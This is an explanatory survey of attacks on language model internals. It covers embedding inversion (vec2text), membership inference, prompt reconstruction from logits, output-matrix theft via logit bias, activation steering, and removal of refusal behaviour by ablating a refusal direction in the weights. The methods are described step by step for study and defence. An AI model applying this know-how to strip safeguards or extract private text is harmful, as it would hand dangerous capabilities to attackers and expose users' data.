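# Attacks on the internals of language models: embedding inversion, membership inference, activation steering and refusal ablation

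## What a language model computes inside, and how it can be read or changed

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. It computes these probabilities through billions of multiplications and additions. Whoever runs the model can save, copy or overwrite the intermediate results, and attacks on a model's internals read or change these numbers.

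Researchers have studied four such attacks extensively. Embedding inversion reconstructs a text from the vector (a list of numbers) that a search database stores for it. Membership inference tests whether a given text was in the model's training data. Activation steering changes the model's behavior by altering its intermediate results during a run. Refusal ablation removes a chat model's tendency to decline harmful requests.

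A language model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one input to the next. Its activations are vectors that it computes while processing a particular input, and they disappear afterwards unless somebody stores them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and edit. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two such models, with 116.8 billion and 20.9 billion weights, and gives their dimensions in enough detail for them to serve as a running example.

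### From a sentence to the next word

When a language model is given the text "Paris is the capital of", a program called the tokenizer first splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The gpt-oss vocabulary has 201,088 tokens. For simplicity, we treat each of the five words here as one token.

The model then looks up each token's row, called the token embedding, in a large table of weights. In both gpt-oss models, each row has 2,880 numbers and the whole table has about 579 million. At this point the embedding for "capital" is the same whether the sentence is about cities, money or punishment, because the lookup depends only on the token.

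Context comes in through the layers, of which gpt-oss-20b has 24 and gpt-oss-120b has 36. Each layer has two parts, an attention block and a feed-forward network, and both do their work by addition: they take in the current vector at a token position, compute something from it, and add the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, use the name residual stream for the running total, which at any point is the token embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added. The value of the residual stream at one layer and one token position is a hidden state. Leaving out some rescaling steps, the rule for one layer is:

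hidden state after the layer = hidden state before it + attention output + feed-forward output

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that, in the standard design, a model's components communicate across layers and positions only through the residual stream. An attacker who has the hidden states of all positions at one layer therefore has everything the later layers have to work with, and one who can change those hidden states can change what the later layers compute. Elhage and colleagues point out that information a layer adds to the stream stays there unless a later layer actively deletes it.

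Attention is the only one of the two parts that moves information between positions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out the steps. At the last position, the one for "of", an attention head (one of several small units that run in parallel) computes a vector called the query. It also computes a key and a value for that position and each earlier one. The head multiplies the query with each key to get a score, scales the scores, and converts them into shares that sum to 1. The share might be 0.7 for "Paris" and 0.2 for "capital". The head then averages the values, weighted by these shares, and adds a transformed version of the result to the residual stream at "of". After a few layers, the hidden state at "of" therefore reflects Paris and capitals, although the token embedding for "of" had nothing to do with either.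 The feed-forward network then works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by one matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Only the last position therefore has access to the entire input, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) notes, and many methods in this field take their measurements there. For the same reason, the keys and values of earlier tokens never change when new tokens arrive, so the software stores them in the KV cache instead of recomputing them. In gpt-oss-120b, each token needs 8 keys and 8 values of 64 numbers each in every layer, which comes to 1,024 numbers per layer and 36,864 over all 36 layers. (Half of the layers attend only to the last 128 tokens, and there the software can drop older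 entries.) The cache is thus a numerical trace of the whole conversation, and it does not always stay in the memory of one processor. DeepSeek (2026) describes a system for its V4 models that writes caches to disk so that requests with the same beginning can share them.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state at "of" into one raw score, called a logit, for each of the 201,088 tokens in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. If "France" has a logit of 9 and "Norway" a logit of 2, "France" is about 1,100 times as probable. The software then picks a token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

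Some current models don't fit this description exactly. DeepSeek's V4 models widen the residual stream into several parallel vectors per position and mix them from layer to layer. They also merge neighbouring entries of the KV cache to save space. An attack that assumes one vector per position would need some adaptation to work on such a model. The standard picture is still the right starting point, but anyone assessing a particular system should check its architecture first.

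### Embeddings and loss

A transformer produces one hidden state per token. An embedding model turns these into a single vector for the whole text, called an embedding. Some models average the last layer's hidden states over all positions, and others keep the hidden state of a single position, such as the last. Developers train these models so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. An embedding has the same number of entries for a five-word sentence as for a full page. To search its documents by meaning, a company computes an embedding for each passage, stores the embeddings in a database, and compares the query's embedding with them. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the original wording is lost.

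Membership inference depends on a different quantity, the loss. A model assigns a probability to a whole text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each one given the tokens before it. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities:

loss = −(1/(n−1)) × [log P(t₂ | t₁) + log P(t₃ | t₁, t₂) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)]

where t₁ to tₙ are the tokens. In plain words, it is the model's surprise at the text. Suppose that for "Paris is the capital of France" the probabilities of the five tokens after "Paris" are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8 (invented figures). With natural logarithms the loss is 1.09. Replace "France" with "Norway", at a probability of 0.0001, and the loss rises to 2.89. Pretraining, the first and longest phase of training, consists of adjusting the weights so that the loss on the training texts falls. A text from that collection may for this reason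 have a lower loss than a comparable text from outside it. It may also have a low loss simply because it is predictable, which is where the difficulty of membership inference begins.

### What safety training adds

After pretraining alone, a model continues text, and it will continue a request for something dangerous much as it would any other text. To turn it into a chat assistant, developers train it further on conversations. They wrap each message in a chat template, a fixed set of marker tokens that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. They also train the model to refuse some requests. OpenAI reports that it taught the gpt-oss models to refuse requests for a wide range of content, including illicit advice. It also filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of the pretraining data. Filtering tries to keep knowledge out of the weights, while refusal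 training leaves in place whatever knowledge is there and adds a learned tendency to decline.

The tendency to refuse is stored in the same weights as the model's other behavior, not in a separate component that can be switched off, and it acts through the same additions to the residual stream. A company that serves a model over the internet may add external filters, but these are not included with downloaded weights. The probabilities for the first token of a reply depend only on the final hidden state at the last position of the prompt, so if those probabilities favor "I'm sorry" for one prompt and "Sure" for another, the two hidden states must differ. The 2,880 numbers in the hidden state therefore contain some pattern that indicates whether the model is about to refuse, and the practical question is how complicated that pattern is.

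### Concepts as directions

A good deal of evidence suggests that many concepts correspond to directions in activation space, the space in which each hidden state is a point. A direction is a fixed pattern across all the numbers in a hidden state, and the further a hidden state lies along it, the more strongly the concept is present. The classic example comes from vectors for single words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen".

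*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) defines a representation as linear if each feature of the input has its own direction and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The paper suggests that networks might work this way because most of their computation is linear, meaning that they multiply by fixed weights and add, so a later layer can measure a feature that lies along a direction in one such step. It also shows in small artificial networks that a model can store more features than its vectors have numbers by using directions that are almost at right angles, which it calls superposition. Superposition causes interference, in which a change along one direction slightly changes the apparent strength of other features. An attacker who edits one behaviour can therefore disturb others unintentionally.

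*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false, since language models represent the days of the week, for example, as points on a circle. Many cases support the weak version, including refusal, but each covers only the model, layer, feature and dataset that researchers tested. The choice of feature alone can determine the result. Researchers trained a small model on the board game Othello and looked for a linear representation of which squares held black and which held white stones. They recovered it with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when they looked for the current player's stones and the opponent's instead.

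The layers of a language model communicate by addition, but this does not guarantee that adding a direction will have the intended effect. The note *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains that if someone adds a vector at layer 10, every later layer receives a different input and responds to it non-linearly. In experiments, such additions often have the intended effect, but in principle any new model could be an exception.

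Safety training may also build on distinctions that the model learned in pretraining. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory on language models, describes work on pretraining checkpoints in which concepts related to trustworthiness became linearly separable early on. Refusal training may then largely consist of attaching a new response to a distinction the model already represents, though this is an interpretation that the checkpoint result does not establish.

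### Difference in means

The simplest way to find a candidate direction is to compute a difference in means, which requires no training. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the concept of interest, record the hidden states at the same layer and position, and subtract the second set's average from the first's. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) use this method with harmful and harmless instructions in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. They record the hidden states at the template tokens that follow the instruction, where the model has already processed the whole request.

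In a simplified example, each hidden state has only two numbers. Two harmful prompts produce the hidden states (3, 2) and (5, 4), with a mean of (4, 3). Two harmless prompts produce (0, −2) and (2, 0), with a mean of (1, −1). The difference in means is (4, 3) − (1, −1) = (3, 4).

This vector's length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, the distance between the two means. Dividing the vector by its length gives the unit direction (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying each number in a hidden state by the matching number in the unit direction and adding the products gives the state's position along that direction. The harmful mean scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.8 and the harmless mean scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.2, a gap equal to the vector's length of 5. The two harmful prompts score 3.4 and 6.2, and the two harmless ones score −1.6 and 1.2, so a cut-off at 2 would separate them. Steering adds a multiple of such a vector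 to the hidden state, and ablation removes the hidden state's component along the unit direction.

The method captures every average difference between the two sets of prompts, including unintended ones. If all the harmful prompts were commands and all the harmless ones were questions, the vector would mix harmfulness with grammar. Harmfulness and refusal are also hard to separate, because a safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and answers most harmless ones. The vector could reflect either the model's recognition of harm or its tendency to refuse. Researchers can only begin to separate the two by changing the activations and observing the replies.

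### Attacks that read and attacks that write

The four attacks differ in whether they read or change the model's numbers, and in whether they concern the user's input, the training data or the model's behaviour.

| Attack | Reads or writes | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding inversion (hidden-state inversion, if the source is hidden states or a KV cache) | Reads | The user's input, or a document that someone has stored |
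| Membership inference | Reads | The training data |
| Activation steering | Writes, while the model runs | The model's behaviour |
| Refusal ablation | Writes, while the model runs or permanently in the weights | The model's behaviour |

A reading attack threatens confidentiality but leaves the model unchanged. The harm from a writing attack comes from what the altered model then does for the attacker, since the alteration reveals no text by itself. The access an attacker needs ranges from a leaked database to full control of the weights.

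*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) classifies attacks differently, by whether they run from data to data, data to model, model to data, or model to model. It puts membership inference in the model-to-data class and jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get a model to answer what it would otherwise refuse, in the data-to-model class. This works well for attacks on training, but it counts both a user's new message and a web page that a developer collected years ago as "data". For someone judging exposure, these are different problems with different victims and mostly different remedies.

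An attacker who works through the prompt controls only the input tokens, and the model's layers, as shaped by safety training, determine everything that follows. The four attacks on internals work directly with the numbers inside the model, so even if a model withstands every known jailbreak, an attacker may still be able to recover text from its embeddings and remove its refusals.

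## Working out which attacks an adversary can mount

Judging a system's exposure starts with listing what each likely adversary has access to. Someone who has downloaded the weights can ablate a refusal direction with free software, but even a skilled attacker cannot do it through a chat window alone. The assessor needs separate lists for a paying customer, another tenant of the same cloud hardware, an employee with access to a database and a thief with a copy of the weights, because each has access to different things.

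| What the adversary holds | A setting where this happens | What becomes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Text output | A public chatbot, or a search tool that answers from documents | None of the four attacks in its usual form, but partial reconstruction of hidden prompts |
| Token probabilities | A paid interface that returns log-probabilities | Membership inference; better reconstruction of hidden prompts |
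| Embeddings | A leaked copy of a vector database | Embedding inversion, given queries to the embedding model or some known pairs of texts and embeddings |
| Hidden states or a KV cache | Split inference, where a phone runs the first layers and a server runs the rest; cloud customers who share a cache | Hidden-state inversion |
| Permission to modify activations | A hosted steering or research interface | Activation steering; refusal ablation at run time, if the interface accepts any vector at every layer |
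| Full weights | A downloaded open-weight model; stolen weights | Refusal ablation as a permanent edit; unrestricted steering; membership inference with any internal signal |

In split inference, the phone sends hidden states over the network instead of text, so the server's operator sees those hidden states. Shared caches are a risk in ordinary data centres too. *LLMs in Cloud* (Noor, Rafee and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how data centres serve language models, lists prompts leaking between customers among the dangers of sharing KV caches.

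The table is ordered roughly from least to most control, but a higher level does not always include the lower ones. For example, a stolen vector database gives no control over the chatbot that uses it. Someone with downloaded weights can compute every activation for their own inputs, but to read a stranger's text they would still need that stranger's embeddings, hidden states or cache. The assessor therefore has to consider access to the model and access to the victim's data separately.

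### Why the attacks need different access

Refusal ablation needs the most access to the model. The attacker must read activations to estimate the refusal direction, then edit every weight matrix that writes to the residual stream so that nothing the model adds there has a component along that direction. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a defence against the attack, describes this edit. A prompt can push hidden states away from refusal, but it cannot stop later layers from writing the refusal direction back in. An attacker could achieve the same effect without the weights through an interface that let customers read activations and subtract a vector of their choice at every layer.

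Steering with freely chosen vectors requires the same permission. A provider can offer something more limited, such as a menu of preset directions with a cap on their strength. It can also log what customers do and withdraw the feature if they abuse it.

Hosted fine-tuning is a form of write access that an assessor could easily overlook. The customer uploads training examples, the provider adjusts the weights, and the customer uses the resulting model without seeing its weights. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, cite several studies in which fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety training. They name GPT-3.5 as a closed model that customers could fine-tune. This attack differs from refusal ablation, but an assessor should check whether the provider sells fine-tuning before assuming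 that a closed model's refusals cannot be removed.

To invert an embedding, an attacker needs the stored vector and some way to learn how the embedding model turns text into vectors, but no control over any model. *Embedding Inference Attack* (Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte, 2026) compares the published inversion methods and finds that each requires either queries to the embedding model or leaked pairs of texts and embeddings. Many embedding models are sold to the public, so an attacker who knows which model to query can often do so easily.

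Keeping the embedding model's name secret is a weak protection. Raelijohn and colleagues show that a user can identify the model behind a search tool by seeing only which documents it returns, without scores or ranking. The attacker sends a query to the tool and runs the same query through each candidate model on the same collection of documents. If the tool returns documents A, B and C and a candidate returns A, B and D, the attacker rules that candidate out. The method assumes that the documents are public and that the true model is among the candidates. It reveals only the model's name, so the attacker still has to steal the vectors.

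The basic membership inference test uses the model's loss on the candidate text, which is calculated from the probability of every token in that text. An adversary with the weights can compute these probabilities and also see internal signals, such as which sub-networks processed each token. An adversary using a hosted interface can run the test only if the interface returns probabilities for submitted text, and some return them only for tokens that the model generates. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) report in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that OpenAI's customers could get the probabilities of submitted text by combining two settings, until OpenAI removed the option in 2023.

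### What closed models have leaked

Carlini and colleagues also showed that token probabilities could reveal some of a closed model's weights. They recovered the output layer, the model's final matrix. With the dimensions of gpt-oss, it produces 201,088 logits from a hidden state of only 2,880 numbers. However many prompts someone submits, every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same 2,880 patterns, which are the columns of the matrix:

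logits = output matrix × final hidden state

If a model's hidden state has 2,880 numbers, an attacker who collects its logits for random prompts will find that the first 2,880 lists are linearly independent and every later list is a linear combination of them. The attacker can therefore find the length of the hidden state by counting the independent lists. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model whose hidden states have 2,048 numbers, the count stopped growing at 2,048. A standard matrix factorisation of the collected logits then gives the output matrix, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

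Carlini and colleagues knew of no production interface that returned all the logits. OpenAI's returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers add a chosen number, called a logit bias, to the logits of up to 300 tokens. A customer could combine these features to recover every token's logit relative to that of a reference token. Suppose the reference token, "France", has a logit of 9 and some unlikely token has a logit of −4. Adding 12 to the unlikely token's logit raises it to 8 and brings the token into the top five. The two log-probabilities now differ by 1, and adding back the 12 gives the true gap of 13. Each query can compare four tokens with the reference token, so a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 25,000 queries per prompt.

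OpenAI permitted tests on five of its models. For ada, recovering the length of the hidden state (1,024) cost about $1 and recovering the whole output matrix cost $4. For babbage (2,048), the costs were $2 and $12. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, recovering the length alone cost about $200. Carlini and colleagues estimated that its full matrix would cost roughly $2,000 to recover, but they did not extract it. OpenAI confirmed that all five lengths were correct.

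The practical damage was small. In a model the size of gpt-oss-120b, the output matrix would hold about 0.5% of the weights. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers, which are non-linear, and no immediate practical use for the attack itself. Wang and Luan note that model extraction can help an attacker mount other attacks, such as recovering training data, but an output matrix alone is not enough for steering or refusal ablation. The same method was more directly useful for membership inference. Two queries, one with the bias and one without, would have given the probability of any chosen next token, so a customer could have worked out the loss of a text one token at a time.

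OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces in response, to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. The attack was about ten times cheaper when a customer could use logit bias and log-probabilities together, so forbidding that combination can make it much less attractive. Withholding log-probabilities does not stop the attack, because the best method using logit bias alone still recovered each logit in 3.7 queries, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were also available. These figures describe interfaces in early 2024. An assessor of a system in use today should check which of the two features the provider offers, for which models, and whether customers can combine them.

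Token probabilities also carry information about the preceding text, including the hidden instructions that many companies place before the user's message. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) demonstrated this by replacing one word near the start of a Wikipedia passage with a synonym. Far from the replaced word, the most likely next tokens barely changed, but the probabilities of very unlikely tokens still shifted slightly.

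To exploit these traces, they trained a second, much smaller model to reconstruct the prompt from the full set of next-token probabilities. They used 2.33 million prompts for training and tested the model on unseen prompts from the same collection, all at most 64 tokens long. It recovered 27% of prompts exactly from Llama-2 7B and 23% from the chat version. On two collections of a different kind, it recovered 8% and 7% exactly from the chat version. Many of the inexact answers still revealed the topic and form of the prompt but got names wrong. For example, the model reconstructed a question about Steinbeck and *Of Mice and Men* as one about Salinger and *The Catcher in the Rye*.

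The attack worked well only with nearly the whole list of probabilities, so an interface that returns just the top few gives some protection. Morris and colleagues showed that an attacker could recover the rest using logit bias, by searching for the smallest bias that makes each token the model's first choice. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens at 16-bit precision, this takes about half a million queries per prompt, which a provider could notice and limit.

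Later work weakened some of these limits. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir and Morris, 2025) uses the same property of the output layer that Carlini and colleagues used, which is that a few thousand numbers determine all the logits. An attacker can therefore compress each list of logits without loss and feed the lists from many generated tokens to the inverting model. The paper's model was trained on 16 generation steps, and its recovery rose by 5 to 27 points when it was given 32.

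An attacker who sees only a model's text can still recover part of a hidden prompt, though less than one who also sees its probabilities. When Morris and colleagues trained a model to guess prompts from Llama-2's replies, it recovered none exactly, but its guesses overlapped considerably with the original wording (a score of 65 out of 100, against 76 with probabilities). *PTP* (2026) extends this approach with a model that predicts the previous token instead of the next one. The attacker collects text from the target model, reverses it, trains the new model on it, and then fine-tunes that model on pairs of prompts and replies. The paper counts any prompt that could have produced the reply as a solution, so a solution may not be the original prompt, especially when the reply is as short as "Yes". Even so, a company should assume that a determined user can work out much of a hidden prompt,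 and should keep passwords and personal data out of it.

### What open release adds

An attacker who downloads a model gains white-box access to it, and the developer loses the controls that come with hosting. Among these controls, Brugere and colleagues name input filters, rate limits, monitoring and the power to revoke access. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) identifies five distinctive properties of open-weight models: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run them locally, the developer's inability to withdraw them, and the developer's inability to monitor their use.

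Unlimited private attempts help an attacker greatly. Refusal ablation requires choosing the layer, the number of directions and the strength of the edit, and an attacker running the model at home can try hundreds of combinations and keep the best. The same attempts on a hosted system would cost money and leave a record. Brugere and colleagues build this asymmetry into their tests. They have the defender train the model once, before release and without seeing the attacker's prompts, then score each defence against the attacker's strongest setting that still leaves the model coherent. A defence in released weights has to hold for as long as copies exist, because the developer cannot patch them.

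Developers cannot in practice recall model weights after releasing them, because users can pass the weights to one another directly, even if the developer forbids it. Kapoor and colleagues cite LLaMA 1, which Meta released in March 2023 with restrictions on who could have it, as evidence that such restrictions are hard to enforce.

Edited copies spread in the same way, so the skill of the typical user hardly matters. One competent person can remove a model's refusals and upload the result for everyone else to download. Something similar has happened with image generators. According to Kapoor and colleagues, shared models fine-tuned to produce sexual images of particular people made this abuse much easier for non-experts than it had been with Photoshop. Some oversight is still possible when people run open-weight models on commercial hosting platforms, because the host knows which models it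 serves. A thief with stolen weights has the same technical freedom as someone who downloads a model, but fewer people have the weights at first, and the developer may not know about the theft.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The danger of an edited model depends on what it can do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. On its index, which combines many benchmarks, the gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so by this measure the gap has stayed roughly the same.

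The gap is somewhat wider on cyber skills. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page has a result from October 2026 that puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on a separate cyber index. The two organisations use different tests, so the figures do not show that the gap has widened again.

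*How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and found that the public ones understate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because they often use outside hosting companies, some of which may serve the open models badly. A lag of four months is probably nearer the low end of the plausible range, but even eight months would leave defenders little time between when a capability first appears in a monitored system and when it reaches one that anybody can edit.

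Refusal ablation adds to the risk only to the extent that a model refuses harmful requests, and some open-weight models refuse so little that an adversary hardly needs to edit them. The Decoder reports in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that when AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Kimi K3, the model's safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive cyber operations.

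### The case for and against open release

The case against releasing a model's weights is that release cannot be undone. If a hosted model turns out to be more dangerous than its developer expected, the developer can add a filter or shut it down. Copies of a released model stay in circulation with their abilities intact even if harm is discovered later, and their refusals depend on weights that anyone with a copy can edit.

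Supporters of release point to benefits that also depend on access to the weights. Arditi and colleagues could find a refusal direction only because they could record and edit the activations of open-weight models, and developing defences against its removal requires the same access. Kapoor and colleagues add that researchers cannot reproduce results on closed models once their developers retire them, and that open release lets more people decide what counts as acceptable behaviour for a model. Release can also protect privacy. A hospital that runs a model on its own machines sends no prompts, embeddings or caches to another company, which removes several settings where reading attacks occur. Some of the claimed benefits are weaker. Weights without training data, for instance, tell outsiders little about what a developer collected.

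Kapoor and colleagues propose judging a release by its marginal risk, the harm it makes possible beyond what closed models and older technology already allow. Their test has six steps: describe the threat, the existing risk and the existing defences, look for evidence of added risk, ask how easily society could defend against it, and state the assumptions. They applied it to seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. In their worked examples, they judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software vulnerabilities and considerable for sexual images made without consent. The judgement about vulnerabilities dates from February 2024 and rested partly on a lack of evidence that malicious users had succeeded. AISI's results are a good reason to repeat that analysis with current models.

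The outcome of the test depends heavily on the baseline. Almost any new release adds little risk compared with the last model that somebody stripped of its refusals. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem, in which many small increases in risk, each acceptable compared with the one before, can add up to a large one. The report proposes fixing a tolerable level of risk first and measuring against that.

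If a model adds little to what a search engine provides, its safeguards prevent little harm, and the benefits of release seem to outweigh their loss. The balance changes when refusals are the main barrier to serious harm, because nobody can reverse the release if the risk estimate was wrong. Whether a given model has reached that point is an empirical question that the marginal-risk test only partly settles. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework neither weighs benefits against risks nor covers unforeseen dangers.

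### Why auditors want the same access

With closed models, the difficulty is that people with good reasons to examine the internals cannot do so. Casper and colleagues found that outside audits of leading models had mostly relied on black-box access, and argue that this is not enough. Auditors can find failures by querying a model, but no practical number of queries can rule them out. With the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to an input would do most to cause a failure, alter hidden states directly to expose problems that are hard to trigger with text, and fine-tune the model to check for dormant dangerous abilities.

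One example concerns sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model adjusts its answers to a user's politics. An auditor who can only query the model is limited to comparing its answers, but one with access to activations can test whether a classifier can tell from the hidden states if the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't, that is better evidence that the model doesn't adjust its answers than a set of matching answers would be, although a weak classifier could also miss information that is there.

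*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for black-box audits, which test the system as it would behave in practice, work for any architecture, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The paper presents black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, which is compatible with the view of Casper and colleagues that it is insufficient for a rigorous one. Auditing for attacks on internals clearly requires deeper access, because a black-box audit can measure how often a model refuses but not how well those refusals would hold up if someone stole the weights.

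Casper and colleagues describe several ways to grant this access without handing over a copy of the model. A developer can let auditors run their own procedures through an interface while the weights stay on its servers. It can also invite them to work on site, as nuclear inspectors do, or bind them with the confidentiality rules that apply to financial auditors. An interface that allows a thorough audit also allows steering and refusal ablation, so its safety depends on the developer knowing who is using it and being able to cut them off. The developer must also be careful about what the interface returns, because Casper and colleagues warn that some outputs, such as products of weights and activations, might allow someone to reconstruct the model's parameters.

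## Recovering text from stored embeddings

A company that uses a hosted vector database often sends the host only embeddings and keeps the documents on its own machines. The host compares vectors and returns the index number of the best match. Other organisations delete the text and keep only the vectors, to hold less personal data. Elaasar and Lopes (2026) warn in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* that such organisations may still hold recoverable text.

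An embedding has room for far more information than a short text contains. Specifying 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 480 bits, while an embedding of 768 numbers at 16 bits each has 12,288, about 25 times as many. The belief that vectors are safe is still understandable, because embeddings have a fixed length and mainly reflect meaning. Only experiments can show whether an embedding contains the exact wording and whether anyone can recover it.

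### From lists of words to sentences

Song and Raghunathan published an early attack on text embeddings in 2020. *ALGEN* (Chen, Xu and Bjerva, 2025) reports that the attack recovered over half of the words in a text, but not their order. Even an unordered list of words can do harm if it contains a surname and the name of a disease.

In 2023, Li, Xu and Song tried to recover whole sentences with their generative embedding inversion attack, GEIA. *ctELM* (Ondov, Chang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the attacker trains a small language model to reconstruct a sentence from its embedding, one token at a time. To recover a stored sentence, the attacker converts its embedding into the format of a token embedding and feeds it to the model as if it were the first token. GEIA generates the sentence in a single pass and does not check whether it fits the embedding.

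Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, tested both methods on 32-token Wikipedia passages. They scored the output by token F1, which measures the overlap between the recovered and true tokens on a scale of 0 to 100, ignoring order. The word-list method scored 51 and GEIA scored 47. Neither reproduced any passage exactly, while their own method, vec2text, reproduced most of them.

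### How vec2text works

The attacker has a stored embedding e and can query the embedding model, written φ, with any text. The task is to find the text x whose embedding points in the same direction as e:

recovered text = the x that maximises cos(φ(x), e)

The cosine similarity, cos, is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction and about 0 when they are unrelated. Trying every possible text is out of the question, since there are about 10¹⁴⁴ sequences of 32 tokens. Vec2text instead starts from a guess and improves it:

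1. A first trained model, the inverter, reads the stored embedding and writes a first guess at the text.
2. The attacker sends the guess to the embedding model and gets its embedding back.
3. The attacker subtracts the guess's embedding from the stored one. The difference indicates in which direction the guess is wrong.
4. A second trained model, the corrector, receives both embeddings, their difference and the words of the guess, and writes a new version.
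5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until the similarity stops rising or the budget runs out.

In the most thorough setting, the attacker has the corrector write several versions each round and keeps those whose embeddings are closest to the target. This is a form of beam search.

Morris and colleagues give an example in which the method recovers a sentence about an artist, Nabo Gass, in four rounds:

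| Round | Birth date | Birthplace | Description | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 August 1974 | Erlangen | artist | 0.85 |
| 2 | 18 August 1954 | Egeland | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 3 | 25 August 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 0.99 |
| 4 | 25 August, 1954 | Ebingen | German painter and glass artist | 1.00 |

The third guess differs from the original only by a missing comma. The fourth is exact.

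For their main test, Morris and colleagues trained the two models on five million Wikipedia passages, using GTR-base, an open-weight embedding model from 2021. The inverter alone reproduced no passage exactly. Fifty rounds of correction raised the share of exact matches to 40.6%, and adding beam search raised it to 92%. In a separate comparison of 50 rounds without beam search, a corrector that saw the embeddings of its own guesses got 52% exactly right, against 4.2% for one that did not. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from querying the embedding model during the attack.

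The 92% figure dates from 2023 and applies to one embedding model, short texts, and test passages from the same source as the training data. Seputis and Langerak (2025), in *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, repeated the test on 1,000 passages and got 94%. They used the original trained models, so their result confirms the measurement but doesn't show that a new team could build an equally good attack from scratch.

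### Commercial embedding models

Elaasar and Lopes trained new vec2text models to attack OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, Mistral's mistral-embed and, for comparison, GTR-base. They tested each attack on 800 texts from each of five categories. The texts were 60 to 80 characters long, and the attacks used at most five correction steps and no beam search. The table gives the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

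| Category | GTR-base | mistral-embed | text-embedding-3-small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 14.8% | 31.6% | 47.4% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 18.5% | 24.5% |
| Paraphrased instructions | 8.1% | 12.6% | 19.8% |
| Wikipedia passages | 9.0% | 9.9% | 14.4% |
| Short code snippets | 6.0% | 7.0% | 9.8% |

The health-related texts are chatbot requests containing words such as "symptom" or "vaccine", not patient records. The attack did best on these texts, possibly because many start with stock phrases like "What are the symptoms of". Recovery fell for all three embedding models on the paraphrases, which are reworded versions of the general instructions. This may be because the attack tends to produce the more usual phrasing of an idea, but Elaasar and Lopes didn't isolate the cause.

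Code scored lowest, probably because the method is guided by meaning, while a single wrong bracket or variable name spoils the match. In one example, the attack on OpenAI's model turned a function that adds two numbers into one with an invalid return statement. A low score on snippets this short does not show that embeddings of code are safe.

Training on five GPUs took about 32 hours for GTR-base, 62 for OpenAI's model and 61 for Mistral's, or roughly 770 GPU-hours in total. An attacker only has to train once per embedding model and can then use the result on every database built with it.

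OpenAI's model led in every category, but this is weak evidence that it is inherently the least private of the three. Elaasar and Lopes trained each attack only once, and a second run might change the order. With 800 texts, chance alone can move a result near 10% by about two points, so it could explain the gap between 9.0% and 9.9% on Wikipedia passages.

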